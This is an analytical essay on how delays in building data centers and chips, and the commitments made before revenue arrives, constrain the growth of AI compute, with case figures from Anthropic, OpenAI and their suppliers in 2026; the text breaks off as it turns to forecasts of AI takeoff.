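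| Existing model, slower sales | 30 months | 1.59-fold | 1.46-fold |
| Existing model, customers waiting | 24 months | 1.69-fold | 1.54-fold |

The survey instead subtracts depreciation, δ, from *a* before applying the delay, which gives 1.49-fold growth for the new model rather than 1.41-fold. That would suit a firm that can replace a failed chip immediately and just has less money left for expansion. The lower figure would suit a firm that has to wait three years for replacements as well.

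Both routes in the table have the same a, but a new model may earn more per dollar than an old one. To make up for an extra year's wait, it would have to earn 1.69 times as much per dollar, because without losses the firm grows 1.69-fold a year on the 24-month route. Companies still have good reason to train new models, since a firm that only serves old ones will lose its customers and its a will fall.

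In the equation, longer waits slow growth further. If a late transformer added eight months to every round, as it did in one project, the loop delay would be 44 months and growth would fall from 1.53-fold to 1.46-fold a year, ignoring losses. If the firm's orders became ten times as large, which would add a year under Epoch AI's rule, growth would fall to 1.43-fold.

### A fixed delay costs a fast loop more

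The same delay does more damage to a loop that would otherwise grow quickly. With a two-year delay:

| Undelayed rate a | Growth per year, no delay | Growth per year, 2-year delay | Share of the continuous rate left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28-fold | 1.19-fold | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.65-fold | 1.33-fold | 57% |
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | 1.69-fold | 35% |
| 5 | 148-fold | 2.39-fold | 17% |

Revenue from two years ago pays for today's additions to compute. A slow-growing firm loses little from this delay because it was nearly as large then, but a fast-growing firm loses more because it was much smaller. Raising a from 0.5 to 5 therefore makes compute ten times as profitable but only triples the growth rate with the delay.

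This also helps a firm choose between earning more per dollar and getting the dollar back sooner. A 1% increase in a raises g by 1 ÷ (1 + gD) percent, and a 1% cut in the delay raises it by gD ÷ (1 + gD) percent. For the example firm with a new model, gD is 1.27, so earning 10% more per dollar would raise its growth rate by about 4%, while cutting the delay by 10% would raise it by about 6%. For equal percentage changes, shortening the delay raises growth more whenever gD is above 1, that is, whenever the firm grows more than 2.7-fold during one loop delay.

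### Delays that vary

Real projects don't all take the same time. If the delay T varies from one dollar to another, the growth equation uses an average:

g = a × average of exp(−gT)

Computing power that arrives early adds more to growth than computing power that arrives late, because the firm can reinvest the earnings sooner. In the earlier example, a site opens either all at once after 27 months or in four equal phases from month 15. If training and revenue add 12 months, a = 1.5 and there are no losses, the firm would grow 1.50-fold a year with the single opening and 1.56-fold with the phased one.

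*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth, treats the delay as random. In its model, a fixed share η of unfinished investment becomes productive per unit of time, so the average delay is 1/η. With a for the undelayed rate, its formula is

g = η × (√(1 + 4a/η) − 1) ÷ 2

When the average delay is 1/a, growth falls to about 62% of the undelayed rate. With a fixed delay of the same length, it falls to 57%. The review concludes that investment delays matter less than uncertainty about how productive capital will be and how much people will save, so a forecaster can safely ignore them.

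That is harder to accept for a fast AI loop. With a = 1.5 and an average delay of three years, the same formula gives 37% of the undelayed growth rate, while a fixed delay gives 28%. The formula assumes random delays, so some projects finish almost immediately, which no data center does. The real figure is therefore probably closer to 28%.

### Why a fully delayed loop stays finite

So far, a has been constant. But larger clusters may produce better models that earn more per dollar of compute, and then the loop speeds up as it grows. In the simplest case, doubling K also doubles a, so that without a delay

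dK/dt = b × K²

If K and b both start at 1, the solution is K = 1 ÷ (1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year. Mathematicians call this blow-up. Real growth would reach some physical limit first, but a forecast based on such an equation still has a date at which K becomes infinite.

A one-year delay removes that date. The equation becomes dK/dt = K(t − 1)², and suppose K was 1 throughout the previous year. During the first year, K(t − 1) is always 1, so K rises in a straight line from 1 to 2. During the second year, K(t − 1) equals t. The additions are therefore the integral of t² from 1 to 2, which is 7/3, and K reaches 4.3. The same calculation gives the later years:

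| Time | K with no delay | K with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | Infinite | 2 |
| 2 years | | 4.3 |
| 3 years | | 13.3 |
| 4 years | | 78 |

The argument works for any power of K. Within each interval of length D, the speed of growth depends only on K's values in the previous interval. If those values were finite, K grows at a finite speed and can add only a finite amount during the interval. K is therefore still finite at the end, and the same reasoning applies to the next interval.

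Finite growth can still be extremely fast. K doubles in the first year of the example and grows almost sixfold in the fourth. Eventually the number of digits in K nearly doubles every year.

*A note on blow-up solutions for a scalar differential equation* (2022) proves the same point more generally, for equations in which growth depends on both the present and the delayed value. Under certain conditions, such an equation can blow up (reach infinity in a finite time) only if it would also blow up with the delayed value held constant. In the example, holding the delayed value constant makes K grow in a straight line, so it never blows up.

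Delays rule out blow-up, meaning infinite growth in finite time, only if all of the feedback is delayed, however. Győri, Nakata and Röst (2017), in *Unbounded and blow-up solutions for a delay logistic equation with positive feedback*, studied a population whose growth rate rises with its present size and falls with its size one time unit ago. They proved that some solutions blow up if present size has any positive effect on the growth rate. In their construction, a weaker effect requires a larger starting population, which blows up before the delayed effect can slow it.

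Spreading the delay out can have the same effect. In *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations*, Ichida (2026) studied growth that depends on a power of a weighted sum of past values, with the most recent values counting most. For every power above 1, the solution becomes infinite in finite time, no matter how slowly the weights fade, because some of the feedback is nearly immediate even when the average delay is long. In *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, Ichida (2026) then proved that powers of 1 or less never produce this blow-up in the same equation.

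A long average wait therefore doesn't rule out blow-up in a model of AI growth. To rule it out, every route from compute back to more compute must take at least some minimum time. Data centers and chip factories clearly have such a minimum, but software improvements on existing chips may not. The minimum also must not shrink toward zero. Forethought expects training runs to get shorter as software progress speeds up. If the first round of improvement took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years.

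### When investors don't wait for revenue

The growth equation assumes that a firm spends only revenue it has already received. If investors correctly order compute D years ahead, growth need not fall below the undelayed rate. With a = 1.5 and a two-year delay, they would have to order for a firm 20 times as large as today's, and a mistake would be very expensive.

AI companies are far from relying on past revenue, as OpenAI's figures show. Its annualized revenue grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, so g was about 1.15. Rearranging the growth equation gives a = g × exp(gD). With a two-year delay, a would have to be 11.5, so each dollar of compute would have to bring in $11.50 a year to spend on more compute.

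The real return was far below that. At Epoch AI's average price, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025 would cost roughly $72 billion. Its revenue of $20 billion was about $0.28 a year per dollar of compute, before expenses. Even with no delay, reinvesting all of that revenue would grow compute only about 1.3-fold a year. Others must have paid for most of the expansion, including cloud companies that bought the chips and rented them to OpenAI.

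Revenue from software or online shopping can support an AI data center years before the data center earns anything. According to Sequoia Capital's *Steel, Servers and Power* (2024), a developer offers a big technology company a 15- or 20-year lease costing $2 billion to $10 billion in total, then borrows against the signed lease. The lenders rely on the credit of a tenant such as Microsoft or Amazon, so they don't need to judge demand for AI.

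The timing of payments matters too. Fernández and Ruiz, in *Time-to build, growth and welfare*, show that long-run growth in an economy with build delays depends on when the payments for a project fall due. Suppose the example firm pays a share φ of the price when it orders and the rest when the compute starts earning. In steady growth,

a = g × (φ × exp(gD) + 1 − φ)

With a = 1.5 and a two-year delay, a firm grows 1.69-fold a year if it pays everything up front, 1.91-fold if it pays half up front, and 2.6-fold if it pays a tenth. The buildings and chips take just as long to arrive in each case. But when the firm pays only part up front, someone else finances the rest during the wait, and the firm promises to pay for it with revenue it doesn't have yet.

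So the equation gives a lower limit on growth for a firm with willing investors and a good estimate for a firm that has lost them.

### When growth comes in steps

The firm receives revenue and places orders all the time, so the delay in a three-year loop doesn't by itself produce a jump every three years. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build*, proved that an economy with a fixed build delay has a single path of steady growth, and that the economy oscillates around that path while approaching it.

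Past uneven investment causes these oscillations. A burst of orders produces a burst of new compute one delay later, which then pays for a smaller burst of orders. The Lambert W function also gives the size of the oscillations, because it has infinitely many further values, or branches, among the complex numbers. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) uses these branches the same way for a system of interacting parts that share one delay.

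With a = 1.5 and a three-year delay, the longest-lasting echo repeats about every four years and shrinks by nearly three-quarters, relative to the trend, every three years. If it starts with compute 20% above the trend, the swings shrink to about 5% after three years and 1.5% after six.

A firm's compute keeps growing in steps if investors wait for the results of one generation before they pay for the next, as Epoch AI expects them to. If each round takes three years and multiplies compute by ten, compute stays flat for three years and then jumps. The average growth is 2.15-fold a year (10^(1/3)). If each round took four years, the average would be 1.78-fold.

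The average growth of 2.15-fold a year is faster than the 1.53-fold a year of the same three-year loop with a = 1.5, because investors pay for part of each step. The firm could grow only about 3.6-fold in three years from its own revenue. Waiting for results limits how often investors take a risk, but they can still take a large one each time.

*Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (2014) finds that, in a model of investment with build delays, more uncertainty always postpones investment, by an amount that doesn't depend on the build time. A longer build time can also postpone investment, but it hastens it when the need for the investment is growing quickly. This may be why AI companies order so early despite being unsure of demand.

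When compute grows in steps, the measured growth rate depends on where in the cycle the measurement starts and ends. The firm's compute doesn't grow at all in the nearly three years between one jump and the next, but a period that starts just before one jump and ends just after the next shows 100-fold growth in a little over three years, or more than fourfold a year. A forecaster can avoid both distortions by starting and ending the measurement at the same point in the cycle.

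### How separate projects smooth the total

Total computing power grows more smoothly than that of any one site or company when they expand at different times. Suppose three firms each grow tenfold in a single step every three years, with their steps a year apart. Just after the largest has expanded, their sizes are in the ratio 10 to 4.6 to 2.2, for a total of 16.8. A year later the smallest grows from 2.2 to 21.5, and the total rises 2.15-fold to 36.2. With twelve firms spaced three months apart, the total would rise by about 21% each quarter.

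A single company can get the same effect by starting new projects before finishing old ones, or by opening each site in phases. Rivals also reduce the need to wait, because once one company has shown that a larger cluster is worth building, others can order theirs without first testing the idea themselves.

None of this smooths growth if the firms all expand at the same time. If all three depend on the same new chip and it arrives a year late, their expansions coincide again.

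### Evidence from models, clusters and chips

In its 2024 article, Sequoia Capital expected construction to set the pace of AI. The next models would need around 300,000 chips, ten times as many as before, and no existing data center could hold them. Companies that had trained models in 6 to 12 months would first have to spend 18 to 24 months on construction. If each model had to wait for the last one, they would come two to three years apart.

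This estimate of how long one generation takes was quite accurate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about 29 months after builders started work at Abilene, where it almost certainly trained the model. But releases came only months apart, because companies overlapped their projects and kept updating existing models.

Sequoia Capital also predicted that the spending of 2024 would show results between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose about fivefold between January and May 2026. The timing fits the prediction, but better methods and faster adoption may have contributed as much to this growth as the new data centers did.

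The size of the largest AI data center is where steps should be easiest to see. Epoch AI records these early changes in the record, measured by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would provide the same computing power:

| Date | Largest site | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
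| June 23, 2025 | Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have also held the record since. The record rises in steps, and the largest step in the table is a doubling. Since August 2024 it has doubled every seven months on average, so a tenfold increase takes about two years and comes from several smaller jumps by different companies. New Carlisle also reached the 300,000 mark before the period in which Sequoia Capital expected results.

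The record for power capacity has grown more slowly, doubling every 10 months since mid-2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is 2.3-fold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for computing power. Most of the difference probably comes from newer chips, which do more work with the same electricity. A new chip generation can therefore make computing power jump even if construction proceeds steadily.

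Such a step can be large at a single supplier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones.

The industry's total has grown more smoothly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That looks like an industry-wide step, though the sudden demand for AI may explain it better than the chip does.

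Nvidia's data center revenue grew by a smaller factor when Blackwell chips arrived than when the H100's Hopper generation did. It rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $47.5 billion the next year, as Nvidia ramped up Hopper sales. It was $115.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI. In the first three quarters of the following fiscal year, when Blackwell took over, revenue was $131.4 billion. At that average pace, full-year revenue would be $175 billion, about 1.5 times the previous year's total. A stronger final quarter would raise that figure, but not enough to match the threefold increase that came with Hopper.

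Total revenue grew as new chips replaced old ones. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that by January 2026, Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, brought in most of the company's AI revenue, and the H100 less than a tenth. Yearly revenue figures might still not show jumps within a year, and they understate jumps in computing power when a new chip provides more computing power per dollar.

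Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new computing power slowed again in 2026, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia ships its new Rubin chips in large numbers. If additions speed up once Rubin is widely available, new chip generations affect total computing power more than the Blackwell figures suggest. For now, it is reasonable to assume smooth growth when forecasting the whole industry's computing power, but forecasts of one company's largest cluster should allow for sudden jumps.

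## How much must be committed before the revenue exists

A firm that orders compute two years ahead is promising money it expects to earn from future sales. The commitment ratio is the compute spending the firm commits to for a future year, divided by its revenue today.

Suppose the firm's revenue is R today and grows G-fold a year. If the firm orders compute L years before using it, revenue will have reached R × G^L by then. Compute takes a share s of that revenue, so the firm has to commit now to a yearly bill of s × R × G^L. Dividing by R gives

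Commitment ratio = s × G^L

Compute cost Anthropic 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so s = 0.5 is a reasonable round value. The ratio is then:

| Planned growth per year | Ordered 1 year ahead | Ordered 2 years ahead | Ordered 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 10-fold | 5 | 50 | 500 |

The example firm has $10 billion of revenue and needs 24 months to build. It must commit to $45 billion a year of compute if it plans for threefold growth, or $500 billion a year if it plans for tenfold growth. With five-year contracts, the total commitments would be $225 billion and $2.5 trillion, respectively.

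Forecasting errors compound in the same way. If the firm plans for tenfold growth a year and gets fivefold, its revenue is half of what it expected after one year and a quarter after two, or $250 billion instead of $1 trillion. The compute bill is still $500 billion, twice the revenue.

If revenue grows H-fold a year instead of the planned G-fold, compute takes s × (G ÷ H)^L of actual revenue. Revenue just covers the cost of compute when H = G × s^(1/L). With s = 0.5, a firm that planned for tenfold annual growth needs at least 7.1-fold growth if it ordered two years ahead, but only fivefold if it ordered one year ahead. A shorter lead time therefore lets a firm survive a much larger forecasting error.

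### Amodei's arithmetic for 2027

In February 2026, Amodei described this problem to Patel using figures close to Anthropic's own. Annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute starting at the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

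The $800 billion example is fragile because the company in it spends all its expected revenue on compute, which makes s equal to 1 and the commitment ratio 100. If compute took half of expected revenue, the company could still pay for it out of $800 billion. Fivefold growth would ruin the company even then, so Amodei's broader point doesn't depend on the extreme assumption.

Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth but not for a tenfold increase every year, accepting that it might have to turn some customers away. He had explained the policy at a conference in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects growth to exceed about nine times in ten.

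Growth in 2026 has been close to the scenario Amodei thought too risky to plan for. The run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, and two more months at October's pace would take it to about $105 billion. A company that had ordered computing power for tenfold growth would have been right about the first year, but it would still need another tenfold increase in 2027 to pay the bill in Amodei's example.

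### Patel's objection

Patel thought this caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Patel said that if he believed the forecast, he would buy $5 trillion of compute. Human wages total roughly $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do the work of top scientists should be worth trillions. If existing companies were slow to hire these AI systems, the systems could start their own companies or work on improving AI.

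Amodei replied that nobody could buy $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027, because that much doesn't exist. He also argued that the industry was already building roughly what Patel had in mind. He estimated that it would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the amount built would about triple each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. A gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the capacity built in 2029 alone would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

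Amodei asked whether a company that bought $1 trillion of computing power a year would gain substantially more than one that bought $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain, but said that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Patel mostly argues about how much the compute would be worth, while Amodei worries about when the money would arrive. Both could be right. A company with enormously valuable AI could still miss its payments if customers took an extra year to adopt it, and using the AI for more research wouldn't bring in money in the meantime. Patel's position is much stronger if investors would fund the company through that year.

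### Profit as a forecasting error

Amodei also told Patel that an AI company profits when it underestimates demand and loses money when it overestimates it. The table shows his simplified industry at different levels of demand. The industry has $100 billion of compute and earns $3 of revenue for each dollar of compute that serves customers.

| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute for research | Profit |
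|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion (as planned) | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

On these numbers, a company that predicts demand perfectly makes a $50 billion profit, as Amodei acknowledged later in the conversation. It loses money only if revenue is more than a third below plan. His claim therefore explains large yearly swings in profit better than it explains whether the business is profitable.

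Patel suspected that a company expecting profits must be deliberately buying too little compute. Amodei denied this and said Anthropic could be profitable as early as 2026 if revenue grew fast enough, although it had told investors to expect profits from 2028.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue grew 144%, but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Under Amodei's model, this loss would suggest that Anthropic had overestimated demand, but the company mainly blames the high price of extra compute it rented at short notice, along with $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The model leaves out the possibility that a company that has ordered too little compute can buy more at the last minute, at a higher price that reduces the profit from its unexpected customers.

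### Reconciling Anthropic's totals

Between September and November 2026, published totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from less than $500 billion to more than $900 billion. The company signed new contracts during that period, but much of the difference comes from what each total includes.

A confidential draft of the prospectus listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure spending over ten years, according to a Reuters report cited by 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave a total of up to $750 billion for a later draft, including up to $150 billion still in negotiation.

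Anthropic's October 26 prospectus left the total commitments blank, as Rijo points out, so reporters added up different sets of contracts. Anthropic disclosed the total a week later, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) explains what it covers.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | At least $518 billion | Ten years of AI infrastructure, in a draft | 龙 |
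| October 21 | Up to $750 billion | A later draft, with contracts still in negotiation | Parekh |
| October 26 | At least $475 billion | Cloud compute from the main partners | Kahn |
| October 26 | $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, and the rest in 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| October 26 | Up to $750 billion | Cloud compute and chip leases | Kahn |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchase agreements and leases, including leases that had not started | EconoTimes |
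| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same, updated | EconoTimes |

The November totals depend on which commitments are counted. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions that the supplier hasn't yet met, or comes from contracts that can still be cancelled. Without it, the total is about $682 billion. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that don't fix a dollar amount. Adding that to the full $895.4 billion gives between $1.05 trillion and $1.07 trillion.

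Some of the increase was real. The most that Anthropic might pay SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion in the September draft to $120.5 billion in October. Its commitment to Google's cloud grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

### Payments due soon and customers who can leave

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, which is 87% of its run-rate revenue of $81 billion. The full amount is about 11 times the run rate, but that ratio is a poor measure of whether the company can pay, because the payments run to 2045.

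Cape Fear Advisors estimate that revenue over those 12 months would be $193.6 billion if it kept growing at the third quarter's pace, and $81.7 billion if growth slowed sharply. The payments would still take 37% of revenue in the first case and 87% in the second. In the second case, Anthropic would probably have to spend some of the money it has raised from investors, since it also has wages and other costs to pay.

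The later payments show how much growth Anthropic is counting on. According to EconoTimes, it expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves about $381 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. That gives a commitment ratio of about 1.4 for a period whose midpoint is about two and a half years away.

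With compute at half of revenue, the ratio formula gives G = (1.4 ÷ 0.5)^(1/2.5), or about 1.5. Anthropic's existing contracts would therefore suit a company growing about 1.5-fold a year, far less than the tenfold growth in Amodei's example. Revenue would have to grow only about 16% a year to cover the compute bill alone. These contracts fit Amodei's description of a cautious buyer, though Anthropic will almost certainly sign more.

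Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. It must pay for some capacity even if unused, while most of its customers can cut back at any time. The $10.8 billion of revenue it had under contract at the end of June would cover about 15% of the $70.7 billion.

Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to narrow this gap by offering large customers lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments, which makes revenue safer but smaller. Price competition could hurt even if no customers leave. At the third quarter's costs, a 30% price cut with unchanged usage would raise compute costs from 58 cents to 83 cents per dollar of revenue.

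### What a shortage costs

Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of the cost of ordering too little compute in advance. The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its total compute spending that quarter. It says this compute costs "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts, but doesn't say how much more.

Anthropic's compute spending rose 77% to $9.9 billion while its revenue rose 47%, which raised compute spending from 48 cents to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At the second quarter's rate of 48 cents, the same compute would have cost about $8.2 billion, $1.7 billion less. If the higher price of short-term compute explains the whole difference, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for capacity that would otherwise have cost $3.3 billion, a premium of about 50%.

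Lower prices for customers also raised the ratio. If the $600 million of revenue that Anthropic lost to price cuts and discounts is added back, the same calculation gives a premium of about 40%. This estimate is rough, because Anthropic may have chosen to do more research, and efficiency improvements would have hidden some of the extra cost.

The shortage was expensive but manageable. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan. Compute costs rose by ten cents per dollar of revenue while the margin fell by only four, so other costs must have grown more slowly than revenue.

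Operations researchers have a rule for choices like this, known as the newsvendor problem after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The best order is the one for which

Chance that demand falls short of the order = cost of ordering too little ÷ (cost of ordering too little + cost of ordering too much)

Suppose each dollar of missing capacity costs an extra 50 cents to rent at short notice, and each dollar of unused capacity is wasted. The firm should then accept a chance of 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one in three, that demand falls short of the capacity it orders. It should therefore order for the 33rd percentile of demand, somewhat less than the most likely outcome. If unused chips were worth half their cost for research, the firm should order for the median.

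Planning for the 10th percentile makes sense under this rule only if ordering too much is nine times as costly as ordering too little. That could be true if ordering too much would bankrupt the company. The rule also assumes that the company can always rent extra compute at a known premium. If there were none to rent, the company would lose sales and perhaps customers in a shortage, so it should order more in advance.

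### Renting with 90 days' notice

Anthropic's largest source of flexible capacity is probably SpaceX. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that the two companies disclosed. In June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, and either company could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October, the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month for more capacity, with full delivery expected in December. Anthropic now has two agreements. Neither side can cancel one before the end of January 2027, or the other before the end of March 2027. After those dates, either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

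SpaceX has not named its largest customer, but Bloomberg reported that it is Anthropic. That customer paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the third quarter, which matches Anthropic's spending on short-term compute.

The right to leave protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX has the same right. Elon Musk wrote that the short term was SpaceX's request, and SpaceX told regulators that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. SpaceX is most likely to want the capacity back when compute is scarce, which is when Anthropic would find it hardest to replace.

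Ninety days is also far too short to build a replacement. At the full price, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly twice what it spent on short-term compute in the third quarter. If SpaceX gave notice on the first possible date, Anthropic could lose part of that capacity in the spring of 2027, and it would need to have ordered other capacity long before then.

### Securing sites first and chips later

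Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute through a program called Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land and power, build the data centers and run them, while Anthropic leases the capacity. Cape Fear Advisors quote the company as saying it secures the data centers early and waits to commit to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain."

Buildings and power usually take longer than chips but cost less, so a firm can commit to them two years ahead and decide on the chips when it knows more about demand. In the earlier example of a $4 billion data center, construction was about a third of the cost, and servers and networking made up the rest.

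Suppose the example firm plans for threefold growth, but its revenue only doubles each year and reaches $40 billion after two years. If it committed to everything at the start, it owes $45 billion a year for compute, more than its revenue. If it committed only to the sites, it owes $15 billion a year for those. After a year it can see that growth is slower, so it orders chips for the lower level of demand at a cost of about $13 billion a year. The total is then about $28 billion, or 71% of revenue instead of 113%. (This assumes that yearly costs split in the same way as the purchase price. Buildings last longer than chips, so their yearly share is probably smaller.)

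The firm still pays for more buildings than it needs, possibly for a long time. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Waiting to order chips is also risky when chip factories are full. If chips take as long to arrive as the building takes to finish, a firm that orders them a year after starting construction will have a data center that sits empty for a year.

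The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reports that Anthropic is also pressing its partners to speed up $530 billion of leased data centers, because each server that starts earlier could be very profitable. This is consistent with Anthropic's caution about signing contracts, because once it has committed to a site, an earlier start lets it replace expensive short-term compute and get its money back sooner.

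### OpenAI's larger bet

OpenAI plans to spend much more before its revenue arrives. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation in which OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030. In February it had given investors a figure of about $600 billion, which may have excluded some infrastructure.

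OpenAI's plan has revenue rising from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year. At a steady growth rate, revenue over the five years would total about $760 billion, less than the planned spending on compute alone. That spending averages $171 billion a year, nearly five times OpenAI's 2026 revenue. Anthropic's commitments from October 2026 through 2030 average $106 billion a year, or 1.3 times its revenue run rate. The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat bolder than it is, because it could still cut its planned spending, while Anthropic's figure covers signed contracts and will grow.

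OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion of cash over the five years, $27 billion less than it had projected in May, even though the compute plan had not become cheaper. Stan explains that partners pay for much of the construction, so their spending doesn't appear in OpenAI's cash figures. OpenAI would still owe these partners for the compute it had agreed to use.

A modest shortfall in growth would roughly double OpenAI's use of cash. If revenue grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold, it would total about $475 billion over five years, and OpenAI would need about $285 billion more to spend as planned.

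Anthropic has needed far less of its investors' money so far. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. This is consistent with its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, because $94 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

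### Lenders and shareholders in late 2026

Investors were still willing to buy shares in Anthropic in November 2026. The company had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It sold them for $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). They closed 17% above that price on the first day of trading, while US stock indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

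CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the IPO raised a record $81.3 billion. That is more than the $70.7 billion of commitments Anthropic has due within a year. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Together, these sums would cover about half of its commitments through 2030 without any revenue.

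Anthropic's suppliers may find it harder to raise money. On October 25, Musk wrote that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He predicted widespread failures and mergers among more than 200 small AI cloud companies. Musk has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with those companies to rent out compute, and one post is weak evidence about a whole market. But in its November 2 filing, Anthropic added a warning that if its partners can't get affordable financing, its capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered."

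Anthropic depends on developers' borrowing because it owns so little of its compute. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Developers use such leases to get loans. Without a loan, a developer may not be able to pay the deposits that hold its place in the queue for equipment. It then orders its transformer late and may have to rejoin the queue at the end, so a few months' trouble with a lender could delay the building by more than a few months.

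If the example firm had to wait six months for a loan at the start of every project, its loop delay for a new model would rise from 36 months to 42. Growth would fall from 1.53-fold to 1.47-fold a year, according to the growth equation with a = 1.5 and no losses. Higher interest would slow growth further by making each unit of compute more expensive. The firm might also have to rent short-term compute while it waits, probably at a high price if other firms' buildings are late for the same reason.

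Some of Anthropic's contracts already depend on suppliers securing financing or sites. Cape Fear Advisors report that the cloud company Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and that $34.9 billion of a deal with another cloud company, Lambda, ends if Lambda can't lease its site. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of its $213.8 billion in conditional or cancelable commitments by September 2027. If the financing fails, Anthropic would mostly lose compute it was counting on after that date. SpaceX can first withdraw its own compute several months earlier.

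A company with enough cash can help its suppliers by paying them in advance, as some of CoreWeave's customers do. Suppliers can also help finance the AI company. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Such deals can keep construction going when banks are reluctant to lend, but if AI revenue fell short of expectations, Broadcom could lose both chip orders and the money it had provided to pay for them.

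## How to put the delays into forecasts of AI takeoff

Forecasts of AI takeoff estimate how quickly AI will go from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Most need an estimate of how much compute AI companies will have in each future year. A forecaster can assume that compute grows along a fixed path, assume that it costs more the faster companies expand, or list the projects under way and when each should open. The choice matters most when something unexpected happens, such as a jump in revenue.

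### Compute on a fixed path

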